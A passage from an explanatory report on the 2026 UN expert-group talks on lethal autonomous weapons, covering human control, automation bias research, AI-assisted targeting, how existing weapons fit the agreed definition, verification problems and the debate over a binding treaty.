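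Singapore and Ireland were probably thinking of different weapons. Singapore's example lasts seconds, so a judgement made just before activation is still current. Ireland was worried about a munition that circles for hours. A rule could require a link, or a new assessment, only after a weapon had operated for some fixed time. Ireland's phrase did not appear in the chair's account of the final text.

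According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and a specification of how people exercise both. Human Rights Watch says the final version covers only IHL. The chair's phrase, which comes from the CCW's preamble, appears broader. Portugal's delegate had pointed out during the talks that human rights law and international criminal law also apply in war.

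None of these steps changed any state's obligations. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. The American delegate had said that control and judgement have no status in customary law. The ICRC also denies that control over effects is a new rule, but because it thinks IHL already requires it. The three could therefore accept the same text while disagreeing about whether an army that ignores it breaks the law.

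### When the person at the console is not in control

Besides the British Tornado, Patriot batteries shot down another friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 2 April, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, a Patriot unit detected what looked like an incoming missile but was a false track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready so the unit could respond. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, although nobody had given an order to shoot.

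A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that the army had trained its operators to trust the software, and recommended giving operators a larger role in running it. A stop button would have done little to protect the F/A-18, because the operators did not know they needed to stop anything.

Human judgement can also be worse than the machine's. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's system had recorded it climbing. A rule that only gave people the final decision would not have saved the passengers.

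Psychologists have studied the opposite error, automation bias, since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that pointed out events they needed to respond to. The computer missed six events, which the students could still see on their gauges. Students without a computer responded to 97% of these events, and those with one responded to 59%. When the gauges contradicted the computer's advice, the students usually followed the advice, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

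In a later experiment that came closer to targeting, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed more than 500 people images marked as civilian or enemy and asked them to decide whether a drone should fire (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). A robot or a program then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants usually changed their minds when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

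People do not always defer to machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short course could make operators rely on AI too much until further training corrects the problem.

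In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 Pakistani doctors six cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 73% on average, against 85% for those whose advice was sound, so the training had not taught them to catch the mistakes reliably.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly varied whether the chatbot assisting them was right. Compared with people working alone, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They overruled its wrong answers only about one time in five. Time pressure, rewards and feedback changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

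None of these participants was a soldier on duty, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Higher stakes might make officers more careful, although fatigue and urgency have the opposite effect. The effect went in the same direction in every experiment, but its size varied widely, so armies would learn more by testing their own crews. Airport security services project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An army could similarly insert known false targets into exercises and count how many its operators reject. If software makes ten wrong proposals in a hundred and operators reject one in five of those, they approve the other eight.

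### Software that proposes targets

If a human approves each strike, the weapon falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, so neither tier covers it. Yet some of the clearest reports of nominal human control involve such approvals.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a program called Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

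If that error rate applied to the whole list, the program would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Nobody could verify a person's status in 20 seconds, so any real check would have to have happened earlier.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said that IHL and its own directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' account of what they did. The officers spoke anonymously, but six of them gave overlapping accounts, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show that overworked analysts followed it.

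The United States faced similar scrutiny after it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The *Washington Post* reported in March that Maven, the Pentagon's decision-support system, was running Anthropic's language model Claude. The newspaper's sources said Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. American forces said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

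Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, replied to such concerns in a video message that month. He said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He did not say how long they had for each decision, and his assurance can't be judged without knowing that.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated targeting data; the building had once been part of the base. The report did not establish that AI had proposed the target. If the inquiry was right, human approval did not protect the children because it relied on outdated information.

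These cases support the objection that the split is in the wrong place. Under the 2026 elements, a commander who launches an autonomous munition should limit its area, duration and types of target, but those provisions don't cover an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds. An army could also avoid the provisions by building a weapon that cannot fire until someone presses a button, then telling its crews to press it every time.

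Defenders of the split can answer that the law still applies to decision-support systems. The officer in Gaza has the same duty to verify targets as any other attacker, and a 20-second check may well breach it. They can also argue that the category has no clear boundary, since it could include a digital map or a spreadsheet of coordinates, and that states would never open all their intelligence software to a weapons treaty. The UN General Assembly addressed AI in the military domain in a separate resolution in December 2024.

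That reply justifies a separate process for planning software, but does not solve the problem of the button. The Pentagon's directive goes further, because its standard of human judgement also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Negotiators could instead define "intervention by a human operator" to exclude approval by someone who lacks the time or information to refuse. A drone strike approved that way might then fall within the second tier. South Africa's delegate made a related point on 1 September, when she supported describing a weapon's components as things that "operate together", because some functions may take place across a broader set of systems.

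Governments would resist such a test because it would require them to disclose how long their officers take. A March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint links AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons to wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Türkiye welcomed the idea of indirect control partly because it gave flexibility to systems that rely on decision-support algorithms.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users can no longer predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), using the example of an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might do such things, or the commander if the weapon chose its own targets.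 He also thought nobody could meaningfully punish the weapon itself. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by comparing weapons with bridges. Engineers build bridges to a tolerance that society has accepted, and if a bridge fails within that tolerance, perhaps nobody is to blame. With a weapon, someone is still responsible for setting the tolerance and for using the weapon beyond it. Others argue that a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may kill the wrong people is responsible for taking that risk, even without choosing each target.

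Banning weapons whose effects cannot be foreseen weakens Sparrow's dilemma. A commander who could foresee what the weapon might do is responsible for accepting the risk, and if nobody could foresee it, the commander is responsible for launching it at all. This argument works only if the rule binds the commander and investigators can find out what the commander knew.

Criminal law leaves a wider gap because the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires that a person act with intent and knowledge. A commander who carelessly ignores a traffic estimate may therefore have committed no war crime under it. Some other courts have accepted recklessness, and armies can punish negligence under their own codes. The state remains responsible under Additional Protocol I for everything its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can prove an individual's guilt.

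The same accountability gap exists without autonomy. In the Kabul strike of August 2021, people watched a car for hours and then chose to fire on it. The Pentagon decided that December to punish nobody, having found errors in the process but no individual misconduct. This undermines the claim that a human decision guarantees accountability. It does not show that autonomy is harmless, because investigators could at least ask the people involved what they had seen and why they had fired.

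Some deaths would still have no culprit under any rules. If a commander plans a launch carefully and a munition with a 1% error rate hits a family's car, the commander may have done nothing wrong. The family still has a claim to an explanation and compensation, and the state that accepted the error rate is the obvious party to provide both.

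## Into which tier would weapons now in use fall?

The bans and duties of the two tiers apply only to weapons that fit the expert group's description of a LAWS. Existing law alone governs other weapons. The description is in paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements. Delegates argued over it until the last day of the talks because whether naval guns, anti-tank shells and cheap drones count as LAWS depends on a few words.

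### What paragraph 25 covers

Paragraph 25 describes a LAWS as one or more weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target with force without human intervention. Diplomats call this a working characterisation, and sub-paragraph (c) allows them to revise it.

The words about operating together replaced "functionally integrated", which Israel's delegate had found ambiguous, according to the automatic transcript of 1 September from the United Nations (2026). Under this wording, if one drone finds a tank and another hits it, and nobody approves the strike in between, the pair counts as a single system.

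According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair's rule that capability counts rather than purpose rests on the words "is capable of", which also apply to how a weapon engages its target. Four days earlier, Ireland's delegate had warned that "designed to" would open a loophole (United Nations, 2026). Under that wording, a maker could have sold a drone with an automatic mode and called the mode an extra because it had designed the drone for pilots. American policy still relies on intention. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that can do more than its makers intended could therefore be semi-autonomous under American policy and a LAWS under the chair's rule.

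The verb "identify" was removed from the draft in May 2025 and restored in December, according to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). Some delegates took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, and others took it to mean writing the profile, as Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) reported from the September 2025 session. The ICRC warned that the second reading might limit the description to weapons that set their own profiles. Hardly any weapon in service would then count as a LAWS, because engineers write the radar libraries and firing rules beforehand. Sub-paragraph (a) guards against this by counting a weapon as a LAWS even if people set its potential targets or their characteristics.

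The argument about lethality also lasted into the final week. South Korea, Israel, Japan and Greece supported adding that the weapon engages its target "with lethal force". Belgium's delegate feared that this would exclude weapons that are not inherently lethal, such as cyber weapons, and Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report on the agreed text, omits "lethal". This suggests that the Swiss version prevailed, though a translated press account is weak evidence for a single word. The choice affects few real weapons. Even if the definition said "lethal force", a gun that could kill someone would count when it shoots at a missile with nobody aboard, because "is capable of" also applies to how the weapon engages its target.

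### When people have already chosen the target

Under sub-paragraph (a), a system is also not a LAWS when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or the "specific group of targets", themselves. Norway's delegate said on 1 September that she understood this to cover one enemy vehicle with a known number plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". In her reading, three known soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not form a group, and neither would enemy vehicles in general.

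The chair's recorded reading is close to hers, since his example was a particular formation the attackers had identified. Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC had preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every target in the group. Under the chair's wording, a weapon may choose among the tanks in a convoy and stay outside both tiers, as long as a person chose the convoy.

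Several states worried about what happens after that choice. Ireland's delegate said that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates, and supported a Brazilian proposal to take the moment and circumstances of the attack into account. The Americans suggested the wording "timing of attack" and the British suggested "circumstances of engagement". Singapore's delegate objected that people can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them. China's delegate noted that weapons passively triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War. Their users never know the moment of engagement, so a test based on it would extend the description to many weapons that China does not regard as autonomous.

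The chair's reading for the record did not mention time. If time is irrelevant, a crew could pick out a convoy and launch a munition that can circle for six hours, and the weapon would fall outside both tiers even if the convoy had since parked in a town. IHL would still apply, but the recommended limits on duration would not. New Zealand's delegate had asked for a narrow reading of the exclusion for this reason.

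Sari defends drawing the line at the specific target because the duty to verify applies to a particular object. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a civilian van. A person who picks the object can check it before launch, but if the software picks it, part of the check has to happen in flight.

### Guns that defend ships

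The Phalanx has its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it measures the speed and course of anything approaching, calculates whether the object could hit the ship, and opens fire if so. The radar then follows both the target and the gun's rounds so the gun can correct its aim.

American officials told CNN that in January 2024 the US destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea. Published accounts do not establish whether the gun was in automatic mode. Accidents involving the Phalanx are better documented. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived.

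In automatic mode the Phalanx is a LAWS, because the crew sets the characteristics of a threat and the gun finds the particular object that fits them. None of the three main versions of the first tier would ban it, because a commander can foresee what it will do over open sea, a sailor can stop it, and its target profile does not represent a person. It belongs in the second tier, where sensible limits would include switching off the automatic mode when friendly aircraft are near. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire on their own under human supervision, so many governments have an interest in keeping such weapons out of the first tier.

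### Weapons that search for radars and launchers

Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, which works like the munition in the valley, is the clearest case of a weapon in service that searches by itself. According to Sari, it breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting. An enemy crew can therefore save itself by switching the radar off, which also gives the attacker much of what it wanted.

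Israel has exported the Harpy to several countries, including China and India, but there is little public evidence of its use in combat. The often-cited strikes by Azerbaijan in 2016 and 2020 involved its successor, the Harop. The Harop also carries a camera that lets an operator choose a target or call off the dive. Footage of a Harop hitting an air-defence launcher therefore does not show whether the operator or the weapon chose the target.

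The Harpy is a LAWS, and only the Latin American-led draft protocol, read strictly, would ban it outright, because nobody can abort its attack.

SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, is harder to place. It learns the features of a type of target before the strike and looks for them with a camera, and the crew decides in advance whether it may attack a secondary target. A bomb assigned to one particular launcher is outside the description of a LAWS, but it becomes a LAWS if the crew lets it attack any similar launcher when the first has gone, because the software then chooses the new target.

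Sari uses both weapons to criticise the ICRC, which wants people to make every legal determination before activation. He argues that nobody can classify an object the weapon has not yet found, so on a strict reading every LAWS would be unlawful and the second tier would be empty. The ICRC answers that users must be sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful. That is plausible for a Harpy whose library holds one family of military radars, but much less so for a bomb that looks for lorries.

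### Shells that look for tanks

BONUS, a Swedish and French artillery shell, releases two submunitions high above the target area. Each one spins as it falls, scans the ground with infrared and laser sensors, and fires a metal slug into the roof of a vehicle that matches its target profile. If it finds no match, it destroys itself. Germany's SMArt 155 works similarly. Ukraine has received both, and its forces have published footage of the results.

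Whether a BONUS shell counts as a LAWS depends on what the gunners fire at. If a drone pilot sees a tank column and the gunners fire at it, they have determined a specific group of targets, so the shell falls outside the description. The vehicle under the shell when it opens may still be a different one, because a long-range shell may take a minute and a half to arrive, and a column driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time. BAE Systems, which makes BONUS, gives the search area of each submunition as up to 32,000 square metres, a circle about 200 metres across. If the gunners fire at a wood where they think tanks may be hiding, the same shell is a LAWS and the second tier's limits apply.

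The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sorts these weapons differently. It bans bombs and shells that scatter small explosives, and exempts a munition only if it has all five features in the table. Its drafters wanted to outlaw weapons that spread bomblets over a wide area and leave duds behind. The comparison also includes the CBU-105, an American bomb with heat-seeking submunitions.

| Condition for the exemption | BONUS | CBU-105 |
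|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes, 2 | No, 40 |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | Yes | No |
| Each detects and engages a single target object | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes |

An inspector can check the first two conditions by taking the bomb apart and weighing the parts. The convention therefore bans the CBU-105 for its parties without anyone having to decide whether the bomb is "indiscriminate". The precaution was reasonable, because the makers had promised very few duds, but investigators found unexploded submunitions after the Saudi-led coalition dropped CBU-105s in Yemen in 2015.

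The Convention on Cluster Munitions counts a sensor in a weapon's favour, since a submunition that attacks one detected object does less indiscriminate damage than one that explodes wherever it lands. But it does not require the sensor to tell a tank from a bus, so it is a poor precedent for the substance of a rule on autonomous weapons. It is still a precedent for defining weapons by their technical features. Negotiators who wanted to copy that method could use features that are hard to alter in the field, such as a ten-minute battery, which prevents a munition from circling for six hours, or a single warhead, which limits it to one strike.

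### Drones that lock on to a target

Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a pilot to steer them by live video. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees, so makers have developed modules that take over at that point. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, with or without the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

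Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. If so, an army that needed about seven drones per hit would need only one or two. The figures come largely from people who build or fly the drones, not from published trials, so they may be optimistic. The technology itself is well documented, and the company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

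A drone that only follows the vehicle its pilot marked is outside both tiers because a person chose the specific target. The same is true if the pilot marks a soldier. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers only LAWS, so it would not protect that soldier even if he dropped his rifle during the 18 seconds.

The difficult case is a drone that loses its target behind a building and finds a vehicle on the other side. If the software checks that this is the same vehicle, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice. If it accepts any vehicle that looks like a tank, it has selected the target itself. Both versions could run on the same module, and the pilot might not know which one the maker installed.

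### Drones that reportedly search for targets themselves

Claims that armies already use such drones are common, but most are vague. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes an Amnesty International official on growing reports that autonomous weapons "are already being tested, integrated, and deployed", but does not name a weapon. InfoCom mentions press reports that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous aircraft. Anews cautions that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

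The specific claims about autonomous targeting come from parties with a stake in them. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out some attacks without a human operator. Saker was selling the drone, and no independent witness has confirmed its account. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The service had examined the drone's electronics, including a small computer powerful enough for image recognition. Such a computer could also be used to navigate without satellites, so the hardware alone does not prove that the drone chose its targets.

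The most famous case is from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo there reported that government forces had pursued retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, and that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, government forces had programmed the systems to attack without a data link to an operator.

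Many newspapers reported this as the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill people, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence. The panel did not describe any single strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, and did not report that one had killed anybody. It wrote that the convoys and soldiers were "remotely engaged", which suggests that an operator was involved. STM's chief executive replied in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button, although the company had advertised an autonomous mode. The panel's photographs of wreckage were good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but they could not show which mode it was in.

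### The results

The entries in the table depend on each weapon working as the sources describe. The column on human control covers both the Franco-German test and the stricter Latin American-led one.

| Weapon and use | A LAWS? | Ban on weapons that cannot obey the law | Ban on weapons outside human control | Ban on targeting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, with a crew watching | Yes | Allowed | Allowed under both tests | Allowed |
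| Harpy sent to search an area | Yes | Allowed where its effects are foreseeable | Banned only under the Latin American-led test | Allowed |
| BONUS fired at a column that people have identified | No | Neither tier | Neither tier | Neither tier |
| BONUS fired at a wood that may hide tanks | Yes | Allowed where its effects are foreseeable | Banned only under the Latin American-led test | Allowed |
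| Drone that follows a target its pilot marked | No | Neither tier | Neither tier | Neither tier |
| Drone that searches for vehicles without a link | Yes | Depends on testing and civilian traffic | Banned only under the Latin American-led test | Allowed, unless it also looks for people |
| Kargu-2 as the UN panel described it | Yes | Depends on what its users could foresee | Banned only under the Latin American-led test | Banned if its profile represented soldiers |
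| Kargu-2 as its maker described it | Probably not | Neither tier | Neither tier | Neither tier |

No weapon in the table is unlawful everywhere, so the narrowest first tier would not ban any of them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the rule of distinction can limit when and where armies use existing autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on them. China's proposed ban would not cover any weapon in the table either, because none is known to have all five of its forbidden features. The broader bans would affect weapons that armies want, especially the search drones.

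### Why compliance is hard to check

A quadcopter with a camera, a processor and a warhead could run software that has it find a vehicle, send a picture to its operator and wait for approval before attacking. With another version of the software, the same drone could attack without waiting. The two versions may differ by only a few lines of code or a menu setting, and the drone's parts would be identical.

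The chair emphasized capability partly to cover such a drone when its automatic mode is switched off, but this leaves open whether the drone counts as a LAWS when the mode is not installed. If a drone counts because an update could make it autonomous, almost any drone with a camera and a good processor is a LAWS. If only the installed software counts, an army could avoid the classification by waiting until the day before an attack to install the update.

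The exclusion for specific targets adds a different problem, because it depends on what people decided before the launch. The gunners who fired BONUS at the wood could say afterwards that they had been aiming at a platoon someone had seen there. The United States gave the expert group the example of a missile whose category depends on how an operator uses it, and examining the missile would not show how it had been used.

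Video rarely shows whether a person or software chose the target, since a drone diving at a lorry looks the same in either case. Drones that trail an optical fibre, which both sides in Ukraine have flown in large numbers since 2024, leave clearer evidence. The spool is easy to find in the wreckage, and it shows that the operator at least had a means of control. Jamming cannot affect the fibre, which weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to choose autonomy, although the fibre limits a drone's range and can snag or break.

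### Logs, tests and shared reviews

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system of records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. An army would store the data from each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and compute from the file a short code, called a hash, that would change if anything in the file changed. The army could lodge the hash with an international body straight away and keep the file secret. If someone later questioned the attack, investigators could ask for the file and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

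This would expose an army that rewrote its records after a scandal, but not one that recorded a false approval in the first place or kept no record of some attacks. Computers could produce the hashes easily enough even for the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, more than 12,000 a day, and investigators would need to open only a few files. But a drone without a link cannot send back what it saw, so the records would be least complete for the attacks that most need them. The adopted text helps little, because states removed its references to traceability, as Human Rights Watch reported.

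Inspectors could instead test a drone, for example by cutting its radio link to see whether it still attacked. But they would be testing only the software installed that day. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test and clean the exhaust properly only during the test. Regulators had approved the cars for years before researchers measured some of them on the road. A drone could similarly be programmed to wait for human approval only at a test range.

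A physical lock would be harder to fake. Designers could build the drone so that its warhead cannot arm without a fresh code from the ground station, and inspectors could check the circuit. To cheat, an army would have to rebuild its drones rather than update their software. But the lock would also disable a drone whenever the enemy jammed the signal, which is chiefly when armies want autonomy. Armies might accept the lock sooner for weapons that can attack people, where the case for autonomy is weakest, than for weapons that target tanks.

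States could also exchange legal reviews, as the December 2025 draft encouraged. A review sets out where a government considers its weapon lawful, but other states cannot tell from it whether the government is lying.

A less intrusive exchange could cover target profiles. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) notes that every system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs one, and proposes rules on what profiles may contain. A government could declare that a drone's profiles cover only armoured vehicles without publishing its code. If the drone used a library of radar signals, an inspector could compare the declaration with the file. If it used a neural network, inspectors would have to show it pictures of people and see how it responded.

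Declarations would also give investigators something to compare with the wreckage. Suppose a government had declared that a drone never attacks without a radio link. If its drones carried no optical fibre and kept hitting moving vehicles where jamming had cut every radio link, the declaration would be hard to believe. Investigators could not tell from this whether a pilot had marked each vehicle before the link failed, but they would know which mission files to ask for.

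## Is a treaty needed, and will states agree to one?

Governments could start exchanging attack logs, legal reviews and declared target profiles at any time, but no rule obliges them to. The 2026 elements are non-binding, and the Review Conference of November 2026 did not decide whether the next text will be binding. States still disagree about whether autonomous weapons need their own law.

### The case for relying on existing law

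Most weapons, including tanks, attack helicopters and guided missiles, have no treaty of their own, but IHL still limits how armies may use them. Russia wants to treat autonomous weapons the same way. If a commander sends a munition over a crowded road where it will predictably hit civilian cars, the attack is already unlawful, and a new treaty would only repeat the prohibition.

The United States also prefers to work out how existing rules apply. When the previous Review Conference failed to agree on a treaty in December 2021, its delegation argued for a non-binding text that would clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. One advantage is that governments can revise such a text quickly. States did not amend the CCW's 1980 mines protocol until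 1996, and recognition software changes far more in sixteen years than mines did.

Making a text voluntary does not guarantee that rival states will endorse it, though. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than fifty states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not.

At the preparatory meeting of 8 September 2026, India's delegate asked that any framework leave room for legitimate research and peaceful uses, and that states avoid stigmatising the technology, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Camera software that finds tanks is closely related to software that finds lost hikers, so a badly written ban could deter universities and investors. But negotiators have handled this problem before. The Chemical Weapons Convention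 expressly protects peaceful chemistry, and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers did not stop armies from using lasers to measure distance.

The Indian delegate also said that states "inhabit different security realities". This reflects what is probably the best argument against a treaty, that nobody can easily check compliance. If a permitted drone and a banned one differ only in a menu setting, a state that obeys a ban might face a neighbour that secretly ignores it. The argument is weaker against rules that a state can follow at little disadvantage even if its enemy does not. For example, an army gives up little by limiting its munitions to half an hour over a busy road.

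### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty accept that IHL applies but say it leaves too much open. The ICRC's delegate told the September meeting that the expert group's report recalls general principles without the operational guidance that developers and users need. Austria and Brazil want a new protocol, and Austria wants it to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. New Zealand's delegate said a binding instrument would set common standards and strengthen compliance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, first appealed together for a treaty in 2023 and did so again in August 2026.

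The need for a treaty depends mainly on whether governments all interpret existing law the same way, and judging by the talks, they don't seem to. The ICRC and the United States, for example, disagree about whether that law already requires human control. A treaty would settle such disputes only if its rules were more specific than the general bans in existing law.

Binding rules are also harder to drop. An American defence secretary could rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but a state that leaves a CCW protocol remains bound for a year after giving notice. If it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war ends. Several governments have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty, but they had to do so openly and explain why.

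Before the Review Conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. A ban on use alone would do little to prevent this, because the danger comes from production and sale.

Singapore's position falls between the camps. Its delegate called a binding instrument the "gold standard" that many states want, but said a premature one would not meet that standard. He said it would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

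### A mix of binding and political commitments

Switzerland still aims for a binding instrument but told the preparatory meeting that it was open to combining binding and political commitments. Norway similarly asked for a mandate that would allow prohibitions, regulations and practical guidelines together.

The CCW already combines binding and voluntary measures in Protocol V, which states adopted in 2003 to deal with unexploded shells and other explosive remnants of war. Its main articles oblige parties to help clear these remnants, and a technical annex sets out voluntary good practices on matters such as munitions storage and recording.

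For autonomous weapons, the bans and the duty of legal review could be binding, while advice on simulations, interfaces and training could go into a voluntary annex that experts could update. However, much of the protection for civilians comes from limits on time, area and strikes, and a government that resists new law would try to move those limits into the annex. The split would work best if the duty to set and record limits were binding and only the method of calculating them were voluntary.

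### What the expert group cut to reach consensus

On Thursday 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft of the expert group's report. He had deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons.

The provision's fate depended on one verb, because some delegations refused "shall" and the chair thought that "should" would weaken existing duties. Saying that states "should" not build an unlawful weapon suggests that they legally may. The group used "must" elsewhere for existing obligations, but although IHL clearly forbids using an indiscriminate weapon, a general duty not to manufacture one is much harder to find in it, especially for states outside Additional Protocol I. Some government therefore rejected the legal implication of each verb.

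The chair said the subject might return in future negotiations. Belgium, Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia's delegate wished the report had covered transfers and the risk that weapons are diverted to others, according to the United Nations transcript.

Several delegations treated Thursday's draft as the least they could accept. Switzerland's delegate warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package, and Brazil's said that more dilution would be untenable. France's delegate urged flexibility, noting that the text "is not a treaty".

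The group cut more anyway, including the references to ethics, reliability and traceability and the provisions on modified systems and on weapons that change their own missions. The most serious loss is probably the separate ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, the version of the first tier that seemed to have the widest support. It was paragraph 32 of the July draft, but delegates from Brazil and the ICRC said the week after the talks that the final text does not contain it, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. Türkiye's delegate still mentioned a paragraph 32 among the "must" provisions on the last afternoon of talks, so either the group dropped the ban in the last hours or the number already belonged to another paragraph.

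Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, names the United States and Russia and quotes a person who told the *Washington Post* that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The American delegate had said on Thursday that the draft dealt well with the two tiers and was a sufficient basis for further work, but that he wanted every statement of law to be accurate for states that have joined different treaties.

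On Friday 4 September the chair "stopped the clock" to extend the meeting past its deadline, and the group adopted the report by consensus that evening. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had announced a consensus among 128 states. Consensus means only that no party in the room objected, not that all 128 governments endorsed every paragraph.

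Supporters of a treaty had a practical reason to accept a weaker text, since without a report, opponents could have told the Review Conference that the subject was not ready for negotiation. Norway's delegate argued that the elements were enough of a basis for talks and that negotiators could settle the rest. The ICRC said the same about the bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people.

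### The legal standing of the 2026 elements

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said in a statement that the elements do not create new legal obligations or change existing ones, and that Türkiye joined the consensus on the text as "a technical reference". She relied on wording in the report's recommendations that the Review Conference would endorse the elements without prejudice to the result of future discussions. She added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, or the basis for one. The chair agreed to put the statement on the record, according to the United Nations transcript.

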